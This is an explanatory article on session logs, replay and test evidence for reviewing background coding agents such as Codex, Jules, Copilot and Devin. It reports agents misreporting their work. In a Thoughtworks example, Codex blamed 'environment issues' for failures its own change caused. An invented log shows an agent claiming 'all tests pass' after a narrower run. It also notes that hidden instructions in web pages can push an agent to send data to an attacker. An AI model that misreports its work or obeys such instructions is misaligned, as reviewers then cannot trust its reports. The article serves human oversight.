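# Session logs and replay for reviewing background coding agents after the fact

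## How a background coding agent works and what record it leaves

A background coding agent is an AI system that takes a coding task, works on it unattended on a remote machine, and returns a finished change for review. Older coding assistants suggest a line or a function while the programmer types, and many newer agents run on the programmer's own computer and keep them tied to the session. Jules, a background agent built by Google Labs, instead lets a user start some tasks, close the computer and come back hours later, according to Kathy Korevec, a product director there (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Because the user did not see the work, they can review it only through the new code and the record of how the agent made it.

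### One task, from request to pull request

*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes a real task that illustrates the steps. The task was to change cattrs, a Python library that converts loosely structured data, such as dictionaries, into typed objects. The new mode had to keep the valid fields when others could not be converted, and report the errors. The researchers used Codex CLI, a version of OpenAI's agent that runs in a terminal, but a background agent follows much the same steps on a remote machine.

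A session is everything from the request to the agent's final message, including any follow-ups. It can start from a web page or from GitHub, a site where many software projects keep their code. On GitHub, a user can tag Codex in a discussion or add the label "jules" to a reported problem to start a session.

The service first sets up a sandbox, an isolated and usually temporary machine, and copies ("clones") the project's repository into it, including the files and the history of changes to them. According to Google's *Changelog* (2025), Jules starts a fresh environment in a virtual machine and installs the outside libraries the project depends on. Codex can run a setup script for the same purpose before the agent takes over. When OpenAI launched Codex, it cut off internet access while the agent worked, but users have been able to allow access since June 2025. Because the sandbox is usually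 temporary, anything that happened inside it is hard to recover later unless someone saved it.

Next, the agent makes a plan. Jules reads the code and shows the user its plan before changing anything. *Build with Jules, your asynchronous coding agent* (Korevec, 2025) says that users can modify the plan before, during and after the work. Jules and Codex also read a project's standing instructions, such as coding conventions or the commands that run the tests, from a text file named AGENTS.md.

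Then the agent works in a loop. The language model can only produce text, so it acts by writing a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to read a file, edit it or run a command. The software around the model, often called the harness, carries out the call and returns an observation, such as the contents of a file, the output of a command or an error. The model reads the observation, writes another message and another call, and continues until it has no more calls to make. In the cattrs session, the agent said at step 8 that it would leave the existing conversion code alone and build the new mode alongside it. It also stated an assumption that matters later: the new code would still respect "hooks", functions that developers register to control how the library builds a particular type of object.

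During the loop, the agent usually runs tests, which are small programs that run the code and check the result. OpenAI trained codex-1, the model behind the first version of Codex, to run tests repeatedly until they pass. The model's standing instructions, published in OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), require it to finish all its changes and then run every check listed in an AGENTS.md file, even if it edited only documentation. In August 2025, Jules added a "critic" that looks for bugs and missed cases in each proposed change before the task ends.

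Finally, the agent commits its work, which saves the changes as a unit in the repository's history. The diff is the line-by-line difference between the code before and after. The agent also writes a completion report, a closing message on what it did. The diff and a description then go into a pull request, a proposal to merge the changes into the project, which other people can review first. Products differ on who opens the pull request. GitHub's agent opens one for every task, according to Amplifying (2026), a site that tracks the public output of coding agents. Codex, as OpenAI described it at launch, finishes with a commit and leaves the user to request revisions or open the pull request.

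Run times vary widely. At launch, OpenAI estimated between 1 and 30 minutes, but four months later it reported that some runs took seven hours, as the programmer Willison (2025) noted in *51 posts tagged “codex”*. A reviewer can read the record of a ten-minute session in one sitting, but would struggle to do the same with seven hours of commands and output.

### The trajectory

Luo and colleagues put the whole sequence into a formula. In slightly different notation it reads:

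$$T = (r, s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_k, f), \qquad s_i = (m_i, c_i, o_i)$$

Here, $r$ is the user's request and $f$ is the agent's final message. The loop runs for $k$ rounds between them, and each round $s_i$ consists of the agent's messages $m_i$, its tool calls $c_i$ and the observations $o_i$ those calls returned. The trajectory $T$ is the full ordered sequence. The formula covers a session with a single request; a follow-up would appear as another request at the point where the user sent it.

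The order of steps in the trajectory provides information that the diff lacks. If a test fails, the agent edits a file, and the same test then passes, the trajectory records all three steps. The diff contains only the repaired code, and it would look the same if the agent had written that code correctly the first time and never tested it. The diff also omits abandoned approaches and what led the agent to abandon them.

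The session log is the part of the trajectory that a product stores and shows to users, which is not necessarily all of it. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, for instance, describes a log containing the agent's reasoning and the tools it used to understand the repository, make changes and validate its work.

### Plan, log and report

A finished session leaves three records, which deserve different degrees of trust because they don't all have the same author. The agent writes the plan before most of the work and the completion report when the work is over. The harness writes the log, adding each tool call and observation as it occurs.

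A plan is evidence of what the agent intended, but the agent may later abandon much of it. A completion report consists of the agent's claims about its work, and it may be accurate, inflated or incomplete. Incompleteness can be measured as omission, the share of executed actions that no claim in the report refers to. A report can have high omission even if every sentence in it is true. If the report and the log disagree about whether a test passed, the log is more reliable because its test output came from the machine that ran the test.

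The log can still mislead reviewers because it includes the agent's messages, which may be wrong even when recorded accurately. Only the calls and observations show what happened, and they cover only the commands the agent chose to run. A genuine observation may also come from a test too weak to catch errors. Luo and colleagues suggest comparing the messages, which contain intentions, assumptions and claims, with the observations, which show results. This can expose an assumption that the agent never tested.

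OpenAI instructed the first version of Codex to link its final response to the log by citing line numbers in files or terminal output. A reader who doubted the sentence "all tests pass" could then check the cited lines. OpenAI also told the model to leave these citations out of the pull request text, so a colleague who read only that text would not have had them.

### Replaying a session and running it again

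Replay means moving back and forth through a stored session to see what the agent did at each point. It does not rerun commands or change files, and the session looks the same on every viewing, provided the product has kept it.

Repeating a request starts a new session, which may go differently. The model normally picks each word, or piece of a word, at random according to probabilities, so identical input can give different output. A small difference early on may lead the agent to open a different file first, and every later round builds on what it found there. Conditions outside the session may also have changed: a library may have released a new version, colleagues may have altered the repository, or the vendor may have replaced the model. Google's Jules has been able to search the web since August 2025, and web pages change. That month Google also began saving snapshots of prepared environments,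 partly to make runs more consistent, but a snapshot fixes only the starting conditions.

Luo and colleagues measured this kind of variation in another part of their study. They gave GPT-5.5 the same 100 pull requests three times and asked it to write review comments. It produced 118, 112 and 111 comments, which matched 106, 100 and 101 of the 126 comments that human reviewers had made. The spread is modest, but the task was a short piece of writing. An agent session has many such steps, each depending on the last, so it can probably vary more. A second run can therefore show whether the agent can do the task again, but it cannot establish what happened the first time.

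### The four products

The company Cognition first showed Devin, its coding agent, in March 2024. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) dates the release to November 2024. Devin works on cloud machines and opens pull requests through its own account, so anyone can see which ones it wrote. The name has not changed, and Devin was still opening pull requests at the end of October 2026.

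OpenAI launched Codex on 16 May 2025 as a research preview. Each task runs in its own isolated container in OpenAI's cloud. The name "Codex" also covers a terminal program, a desktop application and several models. Willison first called the background service "Codex Web", then settled on "Codex Cloud" because people could also reach it from a phone app. In May 2026, OpenAI's documentation page *Codex web* still used both names, "web" for the place where users go and "cloud" for the background work. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) points out that Codex, unlike Devin, opens pull requests through the account of the developer who started the task.

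GitHub announced its Copilot coding agent in May 2025. Willison found a pull request from the agent's account dated 7 March, though he called his earliest dates "a little questionable". GitHub now calls the agent "Copilot cloud agent" in its documentation. The agent works in a temporary environment on GitHub Actions, the company's service for automated jobs. A user can start a session at a desk, redirect it from a phone and read the log later in any browser.

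Google introduced Jules, which runs in virtual machines in Google's cloud, in December 2024, opened it to everyone in May 2025 and took it out of beta that August. As of December 2026, it is the only one of the four products that is closing. Google announced at the end of October 2026 that it would wind Jules down and move its capabilities into Antigravity, an agent-based development platform that dates from November 2025, according to Europa Press' *Google anuncia el cierre de su agente de codificación Jules* (2026). By 30 November, Google was promoting Antigravity as its platform for this kind of work in an interview with the project's lead (Schneider, *How agents are reshaping software engineering*, 2026). 24 Канал's *Google закрывает ИИ-агента Jules менее чем через два года после запуска* (2026) reports that users can continue existing sessions until 11 November 2027, after which the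 service becomes read-only, though Europa Press mentions only a gradual closure. 24 Канал adds that users can export their sessions, including plans, full activity logs and code changes.

Codex opened an average of 28,566 pull requests per weekday on public GitHub between 11 May and 31 October 2026, Jules 5,043, Copilot's agent 2,687 and Devin 1,357 (Amplifying, 2026). These averages add up to about 37,700. The total is an estimate because the Codex figure, which makes up three quarters of it, is an estimate.

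### The absent reviewer

Many of these pull requests get little visible scrutiny. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* examined 33,596 pull requests from five agents, opened between December 2024 and July 2025 in repositories with some public following. Someone other than the account that opened the pull request had reviewed or commented on 39.7%, and 24.2% had received a formal review. According to Amplifying's *Jules* (2026), only 3.9% of Jules's merged pull requests in August 2026 had any review on GitHub before the merge, and that count can include reviews by bots. This lower figure does not show a decline, because it also covers small personal projects where the owner merges alone. A missing review also does not prove that nobody read the code, since people can read it without leaving a trace.

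People who check a coding agent's work can do so through live watching or retrospective review. Live watching means following a session while it runs, with the power to redirect or stop it. Retrospective review means judging the work afterwards from its output and records. Retrospective review is the norm for background agents because people use them to free themselves for other work while the agent runs.

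In the cattrs session, a second AI agent reviewed the code with access to the trajectory. After reading the message about hooks, it decided to check the assumption. It registered a hook that should always produce an object containing 999, then ran the new conversion mode on "1". The resulting object contained 1, which looked like a valid conversion but showed that the new code had bypassed the hook. The message helped the reviewer find where to look, but the reviewer had to run an experiment to show that the code was wrong. A human reviewer who opens a pull request the next morning is in the same position, usually with less patience for long logs. How much of what the agent did can they learn from the record, and how much do they have to check themselves?

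## Timelines and step-by-step replay in the four products

To check something like the assumption about hooks, a reviewer first has to find the step where it arose. A timeline lists the entries of a session log in chronological order. The four products differ in how much they put into one entry and which parts they hide until the reader asks for them. In most of them, selecting an entry shows only its details. For replay, selecting an entry must also bring back something else from that moment, such as an earlier version of a file or the point the session had reached.

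### Codex cloud: a message and a command

*Autonomous coding agents* (2025), by a developer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, reproduces the log of one Codex task. Codex had to change how a dashboard displayed two category names, from "Client-Research" and "DeliveryManagement" to "Client Research" and "Delivery Management". Each log entry paired a short message from the agent with the command it then ran, which is close to one round of the loop described earlier. The developer thought the messages were too short to be the model's full reasoning and took them for summaries.

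Even this small job produced nearly 100 entries. The first 17 dealt with instruction files, because Codex was looking for AGENTS.md and the developer had named the file AGENT.md. Dozens more were text searches. Codex ran into the huge folder of the project's outside libraries three times, apparently without keeping track of the previous times. Only about ten entries come from the stretch in which it edited the code. In the article, the developer sorted the entries into phases such as searching, changing code and trying to run the tests. These phases make the log easy to follow, but the developer had to read the whole log before sorting it.

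The most useful information in this log was scattered across entries far apart. Before editing anything, Codex noticed some stray files belonging to Yarn, a program that installs JavaScript libraries, and decided to clean them up. Some twenty entries later the tests would not start, and Codex blamed the missing Yarn files, "which we removed". It switched to another way of running the tests. Its next messages mention long output and then failures due to "case differences" (capital and small letters). Codex then spent several entries on a Python setup that the task did not need, gave up on testing, and reported at the end that the tests had failed because of "environment issues".

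The pull request arrived with two failing tests. The developer said the change itself had broken them and the fix was trivial. A reviewer who read only the last few log entries would have blamed the sandbox. Earlier entries showed the deleted files and the remark about capital letters, which fit a fault in the new code much better.

The article describes no way to move through the log other than scrolling. It doesn't mention being able to select an entry and see the files as they were at that point. The article dates from June 2025, a few weeks after Codex launched, so it covers the early log view, which may have changed since.

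Codex also has commands for following cloud tasks from a terminal. A third-party Rust package documented on docs.rs can read the output of `codex cloud list` as JSON. That output lists the tasks but does not include their log entries.

### Copilot: hiding the subagent's work

According to GitHub, clicking a session in the agents tab opens a log of Copilot's reasoning and tool use, along with the session's length and the number of tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) it used. Users can also open the log from the code editor Visual Studio Code and from Raycast, a desktop launcher.

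In March 2026, GitHub added entries to the start of the session log for cloning the repository and starting the agent's firewall, along with the output of any custom setup steps the project defines. Reviewers previously had to look for that output in the longer GitHub Actions logs. Setup can explain problems that appear much later in a session. In the Codex example, a setup command that the developer had configured created the stray Yarn files, and a reviewer who could not see that command would have had to guess where they came from.

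The same update changed how the log viewer shows subagents, which are agents that handle part of the main agent's job. Copilot often starts one to study the existing code before changing anything. The viewer now collapses a subagent's activity by default and replaces it with a small display of the subagent's current task. The reader can expand the entry to see the full output.

Collapsing a subagent's work shortens the log considerably, and most reviewers probably don't want to read every file search. But the research stage is also where an agent learns about the existing code, and errors made there carry through to the diff. The Thoughtworks developer gave the label task to agents six times, three times to Codex, once to Jules and twice to Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic. The project already had a function that did most of what the task required. The agents found it in two runs,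 but in the other four they wrote a new one, duplicating code. To learn why an agent missed an existing function, a reviewer has to read its searches, which are inside the collapsed entry if a Copilot subagent made them. The small display is little help afterwards, since GitHub designed it to show current work and did not explain in the announcement what remains there once the subagent has finished.

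Copilot's log is also available as text in a terminal. The command `gh agent-task view` accepts a session's ID or the number, URL or branch of its pull request, according to GitHub's *gh agent-task view*. Adding `--log` prints the session log, and `--follow` streams it while the agent works. A reviewer can save the printed log to a file and search it with ordinary tools. GitHub lists no option for JSON output, so a program that processes the log would have to detect where each entry ends. GitHub labels this set of commands a public preview and warns that it may change.

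Copilot's log is a list with some parts collapsed. As GitHub documents them, neither the terminal command nor the web page lets the reader return to the code as it was at a given entry.

### Jules: a feed and a set of typed events

Jules has one timeline for people and another for programs. The timeline for people is an activity feed on the task's web page. According to Google's *Reviewing code changes*, the feed lists each step Jules completes, with a description, any output or errors, and any request for more information. When Jules changes code, a small diff appears at that point in the feed. A pane on the right shows the full diff for every file Jules has modified or added. After the last step, a summary lists the files changed, running time, number of lines, branch name and commit message.

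The small diffs let a reader see roughly when each change happened. Google does not describe a way to return the right-hand pane to an earlier step, or to search, filter or collapse entries in the feed. In August 2025, Google added visual checks for web projects. When a user asks for one, Jules opens the site in its sandbox and sends back a screenshot.

The timeline for programs comes through Jules's API, an interface that lets other software start sessions and fetch their records as JSON. Its unit is the activity, a single event in a session. Google's *Activities* defines seven types:

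- **Plan generated** contains the plan's steps, each with a number, a title and a description.
- **Plan approved** contains only the identifier of the plan.
- **User messaged** and **agent messaged** each contain the text of a message.
- **Progress updated** contains a title and a description of what Jules is doing.
- **Session completed** has no further content.
- **Session failed** gives a reason, such as a failure to install the project's dependencies.

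Every activity also has an identifier, a short description, a creation time and an originator (the user, the agent or the system). An activity can carry artifacts, which Google's *Types Reference* limits to code changes, command output (with the command and its exit code) and media files such as images or video.

The originator matters most for approvals. Either a user can approve a plan or Jules can approve it automatically, and the event has the same content in both cases. Only the originator could distinguish them, and Google does not specify which value an automatic approval receives. A team that wants proof that a person read the plan should test this before relying on the record.

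Activities are also coarser than the entries in the Codex log. There is no event type for reading a file or searching the code, and commands appear only as artifacts attached to other activities. One progress update may therefore represent many rounds of the agent's loop.

### A Jules session as a list of events

The table combines sample records from Google's documentation into one session, which adds tests to an authentication module, the part of a program that checks who is logging in. Google supplies entries 1, 2 and 6 in full, including times and originators. In the entries marked with an asterisk, the time, the originator or both are illustrative. Entry 9 is entirely illustrative.

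| No. | Time | Originator | Event type | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:30 | System | None | Session started |
| 2 | 10:31 | Agent | Plan generated | Step 0: analyze existing code. Step 1: write unit tests |
| 3* | 10:33 | User | Plan approved | Identifier of the plan in entry 2 |
| 4* | 10:40 | Agent | Progress updated | Writing test cases for the login function |
| 5* | 10:58 | Agent | Progress updated | Artifact: output of `npm test`, 42 tests passing, exit code 0 |
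| 6 | 11:00 | Agent | None | Artifact: a patch to be applied to commit a1b2c3d4 |
| 7* | 11:02 | Agent | Agent messaged | Unit tests finished; offers to add integration tests |
| 8* | 11:10 | User | User messaged | Asks for the integration tests |
| 9* | 11:40 | Agent | Progress updated | Artifact: a second patch, containing the integration tests |
| 10* | 11:45 | System | Session completed | No further content |

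In this session, the 42 passing tests ran at 10:58, before the second patch, and no later entry contains a test run. A reviewer can see from the order of the entries that the finished code has no recorded test result, even though the session ended with the status "completed".

The samples also conflict with Google's rule that every activity has exactly one of the seven event types, because entries 1 and 6 have none. Software that reads these records should be able to handle such entries, since one of them contains the first patch, the most valuable artifact in the session.

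Google's *REST API* (2026) explains that activities never change once they have occurred and that users can reconstruct a session from them. This follows a design called event sourcing, in which a system stores every event in order and works out its state at any time from the events up to then. To do the same for a Jules session, call the activities $a_1, \ldots, a_n$ and their times $t_1, \ldots, t_n$. Some activities carry a patch $p_i$ along with the identifier of the commit $b_i$ to which it belongs. The code at a chosen time $t$ is then

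$$C(t) = \text{apply}(p_j, b_j), \qquad j = \max\{\, i : t_i \le t \text{ and } a_i \text{ carries a patch} \,\}$$

The method is to apply the last patch at or before the chosen time to its commit. For 11:05 in the example, that means checking out commit a1b2c3d4 and applying the patch from entry 6. For 11:42, it means using the patch from entry 9.

The formula works only if each patch contains all the changes since its base commit, and Google does not state whether it does. If each patch contains only the changes since the previous one, the program has to apply them in order. Either way, the method recovers the code only as it stood at each patch. It does not recover anything Jules wrote and deleted between patches, or the rest of the sandbox's state, including running programs and installed libraries.

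The API returns at most 100 activities per request, and a filter on creation time lets a program fetch only new ones. The records are good enough for a partial replay, but the user has to build the viewer. That viewer may not be useful for long, because in its statement on closing Jules, translated in 凤凰网's *推出不到两年，谷歌关闭AI编程智能体Jules* (2026), Google does not say whether Antigravity will keep the activity format.

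### Devin: moving to a moment in the session

Of the four products, only Devin's documentation describes a view that can move to different points in a session. According to the documentation, the Progress tab combines shell commands, code edits and browser activity in a single record. A command history lists every command with a preview of its output. Clicking a command moves the view to that point in the session, and later commands appear in grey.

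The grey entries help reviewers avoid hindsight bias. When Codex removed the Yarn files in the Thoughtworks example, the tests had not yet failed. A plain list shows the removal and the failures in the same way, so a reader who knows the outcome may judge the decision too harshly. A view set to the moment of removal would show the failures in grey, as events still to come. The documentation does not specify whether the jump also returns the files and the browser page to their earlier state.

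The feature may also no longer exist in this form. Devin's release notes (2026) record that on 26 October Cognition merged the Progress and Shell tabs into a new Activity tab, "one stream of everything Devin did". Users can search it, filter it by entry type and pin a panel showing one entry's details. Two days later Cognition brought back the Progress tab, this time to show the session's task list. The October notes don't mention the jump to an earlier moment or the grey commands, and the documentation page still describes the old tabs.

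The new stream folds rows under the user message they respond to, so each request has its own section. Clicking on a task in the Progress tab narrows the stream to the work done for that task, which comes close to the phases that the Thoughtworks developer had to work out by reading. But the notes do not cover how Devin assigns commands to tasks, and a reviewer who goes task by task could miss work that belongs to none of them. It seems safer to use the filter only to find a step, and to judge the session as a whole from the unfiltered stream.

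Devin's card for a shell command lists the files the command edited, and since September the work log also shows how long a finished command took. If Devin chained several commands together, the card shows the output of each. Some details take an extra click or do not appear. The viewer clips long commands to a preview, gives only line counts for edits above roughly 5,000 lines, and omits temporary files that Devin created and deleted within one step. Since 9 October, search within a session has also covered collapsed tool output, so reviewers can find text there without expanding each entry.

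Devin can also hand work to child sessions, which are full sessions themselves. They appear as a tree under the parent session, and the reviewer opens each one separately.

Since June 2026, when a session contains several versions of a file, Devin has offered them in a menu on one tab. Devin can also take screenshots and record videos of its browser as evidence of testing, and it adds notes on the test cases to its recordings. A recording is replay in the everyday sense because it shows the screen as it was, but it covers only the parts that Devin chose or was told to record. A user can also open a side chat from any message to ask an AI about the session. The side chat receives the session's context up to that message and cannot edit files or run commands.

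The Files and Terminal tabs connect to Devin's machine as it is now and are not part of this record, so a file that a reviewer opens there may have changed since the step under review. Opening either tab also wakes the machine if it is asleep.

An earlier version of Devin also graded its own steps. According to Devin's page on the work log, the log sat in a Planner tab, and clicking on a step opened Devin's retrospective on it. The log listed times and durations and marked each step green, orange or red, corresponding to the grades A, B and C. Cognition recommended using it to find out which parts of a task had gone wrong. A red mark would have helped a reviewer find a troubled step quickly, but a green mark was weaker evidence, because Devin was grading its own work and could approve a step based on its own misunderstanding of the task. The current documentation of the session tools doesn't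 mention these grades.

### Which of these are replay

Devin's documentation describes jumping to an earlier command, which is a replay of at least the timeline, and its file versions and recordings bring back parts of the session's earlier state. Jules's API lets users replay the code patch by patch if they write the software to do it. The Jules web feed, the Copilot log and the 2025 Codex log are lists that users scroll through. The available descriptions of the four products don't include a way to restore the whole sandbox as it was at a chosen step.

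For many reviews, a list of log entries is enough. A reviewer who wonders why a function changed can search for its name and read the neighbouring entries. Replay is more useful when the answer depends on a version of the code that the agent has since changed, such as when a test passed halfway through a session and failed at the end. With only a list, the reviewer has to reconstruct that version from the logged edits unless the agent committed it.

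In the table, "not described" means the documentation discussed above does not cover the point. For Codex, it means the Thoughtworks article does not cover it, so the feature may exist today.

| | Devin | Jules | Copilot cloud agent | Codex cloud (log view of 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unit of record** | A command, code edit or browser action | Web: a completed step. API: an activity | A piece of reasoning or the use of a tool | A short message and the command that followed |
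| **Time navigation** | Click on a command to move to that moment (documented for the layout before October 2026); search and filters | Web: scrolling. API: creation times and a time filter | Scrolling | Scrolling |
| **Collapsing** | Rows fold under the user's message; long commands clipped | Not described | Subagent activity, by default | Not described |
| **Screenshots or video** | Both | Screenshots; the API format also allows video | Not described | Not described |
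| **Machine-readable export** | Copying of commands and output; file export not described | JSON through the API | Text in the terminal; no JSON option listed | JSON for the list of tasks; not described for the log |

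## Terminal logs and test output as evidence

A reviewer who has found the log entry for the agent's test run still has to decide how much it proves. A full terminal record includes the command, the text it printed, its exit code and the time. The exit code is a number that a program returns when it ends, by convention 0 for success and any other number for failure. Pytest, a common program for running Python tests, returns 0 if the tests passed, 1 if at least one failed, and 5 if it found no tests to run.

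A terminal log shows only that a given command produced a given result in one sandbox at one time. Most mistakes in reading these logs come from inferring more than that.

A test command can return an exit code of 0 even when tests fail. In Bash, a program that interprets typed commands, a vertical bar passes the output of one program to another. The command `pytest | tail -n 5` keeps only the last five lines of the test output, which helps an agent because long output fills up the model's input. By default, Bash returns the exit code of `tail`, which is 0 whether or not the tests passed. Adding `|| true` to a test command also makes the exit code 0 every time. The printed text would still include the number of failures, so a reviewer should read the command and its output along with the exit code.

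### From one passing run to "all tests pass"

Let $P(S, V, E)$ mean that the tests in set $S$ passed on version $V$ of the code in environment $E$. A log entry for a successful run supports one statement of this kind. A reviewer who reads "all tests pass" will usually take it to mean

$$P(S_{\text{all}},\ V_{\text{final}},\ E_{\text{project}})$$

where $E_{\text{project}}$ is the environment in which the team runs its code. The entry justifies that reading only if the tests, the version and the environment all match, or if the reviewer has reason to think the differences are harmless.

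Even a perfect match would not show that the tests cover the request. OpenAI illustrated its launch post with a fix for a command that failed on file names with special characters. The terminal output in the picture shows one passing test, for quoted file names. That is evidence that the fix handles quoted names, but a reviewer would still want to know whether it handles accents, tabs and line breaks. In the cattrs session, the reviewing agent exposed the fault with hooks only by running its own experiment.

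A test that failed before an edit and passed afterward is better evidence than one that only ever passed, because the failure shows that the test can detect the problem. A test that the agent wrote after the fix and never ran on the old code might pass on both versions.

The version of the code that was tested matters because agents often keep editing after a successful run. OpenAI's instructions to codex-1 made a mismatch between the tested and committed code less likely. The model had to run the required checks after all changes, wait for every terminal command to finish or stop it, commit its work, and leave no uncommitted changes. But most projects tell Git to ignore some files, such as generated code and local settings. A test may depend on these files, which can remain in the sandbox without appearing in the commit.

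Some tests pass or fail at random, for instance when they depend on which of two operations finishes first. A fault that breaks a test one time in five will go undetected in a single run with probability 0.8, and in three independent runs with probability $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$.

### Setup and the agent's work

Differences between environments are the hardest to see from a test result, and in Codex they arise before the agent starts. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (May 2026 version) describes a "two-phase runtime model" in which setup has internet access and the agent then works offline by default. Codex makes configured secrets, such as passwords and access keys, available during setup and removes them before the agent starts. The phases also run in separate Bash sessions, according to *Codex Cloud Environment Configuration* (2026), so variables the setup script exports do not carry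 over to the agent.

A test may therefore fail because of the sandbox. In *Codex internet access not working*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user's end-to-end tests stopped with a "network unreachable" error when they called a service named Alpaca. End-to-end tests check a whole program, including its connections to other services. Another user replied that requests from Node, which runs JavaScript, had to go through Codex's proxy. A further post described the same kind of error in an environment with internet access switched on and a list of allowed domains. The error is accurate, but it doesn't show whether the new code works.

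A false pass is harder to notice. Many projects skip certain tests if a password or network connection is missing, and the run can still end with exit code 0. The skipped tests are most likely to be those that check connections to external services.

Giving an agent internet access also creates a security risk. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* warns that a web page or a reported problem can contain hidden instructions, and gives the example of a command that sends the latest commit message to an attacker's server. Users can limit requests to methods that normally only read data. OpenAI also advises them to allow only the domains they need and always to review the work log. A reviewer who searches the log only for test results could miss a malicious command.

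The test runs a reviewer reads come from the agent's phase, because "the model trajectory begins" only after setup, according to OpenAI's (2025) addendum to the system card (a safety document) for its o3 and o4-mini models. The setup output instead shows whether the agent had a working environment. In the Thoughtworks example, the stray Yarn files came from setup.

OpenAI has since reorganised setup, relaunching Codex cloud with reusable environments at the end of September 2026, as VeitB announced in *Meet the all new Codex Cloud* (2026). According to CodeReport Global's *OpenAI Codex Cloud* (2026), Codex now inspects the project, prepares the environment and tests it. The user reviews a setup report and the prepared files, then publishes the environment, and each new task starts from that published state. Since colleagues can share an environment, the person reviewing a pull request may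 never have seen the setup report.

An existing task keeps its own saved files, including uncommitted changes and installed tools, even after someone republishes the environment. A test in a follow-up could therefore pass because of a tool that exists only in that task's sandbox. The handling of secrets has also changed. For what CodeReport Global calls a network secret, a program receives a placeholder, and a proxy substitutes the real value in requests to allowed destinations, so the older rule that secrets disappear before the agent starts may no longer apply to every task.

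Copilot's session log has shown setup alongside the agent's work since GitHub added setup entries in March 2026. When a test fails to reach a server, the firewall entry points to a network restriction as a possible cause. The more verbose logs are still in GitHub Actions, so a reviewer may have to look there if the session log does not explain a setup problem.

### Codex's citations

In a session with hundreds of entries, a reviewer also needs to find the run behind a particular claim. In its launch announcement, OpenAI promised that Codex would provide "verifiable evidence" of its actions by citing terminal logs and test outputs. The system card addendum adds that OpenAI trained Codex to provide these citations. Neither document explains how the training rewarded citations or reports how often they were correct.

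The instructions for codex-1 define the citation format. A file citation contains the letter F, the file's path and a line number or range. A terminal citation contains an identifier for one block of output and the line numbers within it. In a report on a pull request, the model was to cite files when it summarised the changes and terminal output when it described testing. When answering a question about the code, it was to cite the terminal only if verifying the answer, such as a line count, required a command. It also had to make sure that the line numbers were right and that the cited text was directly relevant to the words before the citation.

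Suppose a report cites two lines of terminal output as evidence that the invoice tests pass, and the lines include "18 passed". That output supports the claim for that run. The reader may still have to check the lines above to learn which command produced it, and needs the later entries to learn whether the agent edited the code afterwards. A citation to a file is weaker evidence because it shows only that a line of code exists, not that it works.

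The model also chooses what to cite, so it can accurately cite a passing run without revealing a failing one elsewhere in the log. OpenAI assured users in its launch post that Codex would openly report test failures, and in the Thoughtworks session it did, but it blamed the environment for failures that its own change had caused. A citation would have confirmed that the tests failed but would not have corrected the explanation.

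It is unclear whether Codex cloud still produces these citations. OpenAI's claim about training concerns codex-1, and the company has replaced its models several times since. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) covers GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025, and *GPT-6.2* describes what a November 2026 model adds to Codex. In its guide to the relaunched service, CodeReport Global tells users to review the changed files and test results but does not mention citations.

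Asking for evidence in the request is safer. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* suggests telling the agent to "Report the commands and results", and a sample prompt in OpenAI's *Quickstart* asks for "Evidence (tests/logs)". CodeReport Global more bluntly recommends telling Codex not to claim a check passed unless the check ran. These prompts should make a report easier to check, though the agent still writes it.

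### Stored results, screenshots and recordings

Jules has the clearest documented format for a single test result, since its API stores the command, output and exit code together. But in Google's sample of an `npm test` run, the artifact includes neither the code version nor the test names. A reviewer has to infer the version from the patches before and after the run.

Teams using Codex can also send a record of each tool call to their own server, though this feature is off by default. According to OpenAI's *Codex*, the product's full documentation as of March 2026, the record includes the call's duration, whether it succeeded and a snippet of the output. The snippet could easily leave out the number of skipped tests.

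Devin's documentation does not mention exit codes in its description of the command history. According to the documentation, Devin can do several things at once, such as running a command while it reads files. If an edit overlaps with a test run, the order of the log entries won't show which version of the code the test used, so the reviewer would need the start time and duration of the run.

Devin's users can also take over the machine and run the test themselves. This checks the agent's result directly, but because the test runs in the same sandbox, its result may depend on the same leftover files and installed tools.

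Devin's screenshots and recordings show things that terminal output misses, such as a button hidden behind a menu. A screenshot shows how the page looked at one moment. A recording can also show that a particular series of clicks worked, but it can't show whether actions nobody tried, such as submitting an empty form, would work.

Devin can save cookies and logins from one session and restore them in later ones, so a recording might show a page working for someone who is already logged in when a new visitor would get an error. Before relying on a recording, a reviewer should find out which account and data Devin used.

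The same questions may soon apply to Codex. According to DoNews' *OpenAI升级Codex Cloud，新增浏览器与桌面操作能力* (2026), OpenAI gave Codex Cloud control of a browser and desktop on 2 December 2026, so it can open applications and operate their interfaces. The article does not mention whether Codex keeps screenshots or recordings of this work.

### A failing test, an edit and a narrower pass

The following log is invented, but each step is ordinary. A user has asked an agent to fix a rounding error in invoice discounts. The project has 212 tests, 18 of them in the invoice file.

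| Time | Entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | `pytest` | 1 failed (an invoice test), 211 passed; exit code 1 |
| 14:05 | Edit to `money.py` | Changes the function that rounds amounts |
| 14:06 | `pytest tests/test_invoice.py` | 18 passed; exit code 0 |
| 14:08 | Edit to `money.py` | Deletes a function that looks unused |
| 14:09 | Completion report | "Fixed the rounding error. All tests pass." |

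The log contains good evidence that the fix worked. The invoice test failed at 14:02 and passed at 14:06, so the test can detect the error, and the edit between the two runs probably corrected it.

The evidence for "all tests pass" is much weaker. The other 194 tests passed at 14:02, but on the old code, and the agent did not rerun them after the edit. If refunds and monthly statements use the same rounding function, their tests were the most likely to break. The agent then deleted a function at 14:08 and ran nothing afterward. If another file still imports that function, part of the program may not start.

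The log is evidence that the 18 invoice tests passed in the sandbox after the first edit, but the agent reported that all 212 tests pass after the second. An accurate report would have read, "The 18 invoice tests passed before my last edit."

The narrow run was not a mistake in itself, since OpenAI's recipe for fixing a bug recommends "the smallest relevant test suite", which gives quick feedback while the agent is still working. But the session lacks a full run at the end. The codex-1 instructions would have required one if the project's AGENTS.md listed `pytest` as a check, although OpenAI noted that users in a hurry could ask Codex to skip such tests.

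The reviewer can run all 212 tests on the final commit. If they pass, the gaps in the log no longer matter much for the decision to merge. If any fail, the two edits are the obvious places to look.

### Checks before accepting "all tests pass"

A reviewer can make most of these checks from the log and the diff:

1. Find the test command in the log. An agent can report tests that it never ran, and a claim with no matching command has no support.
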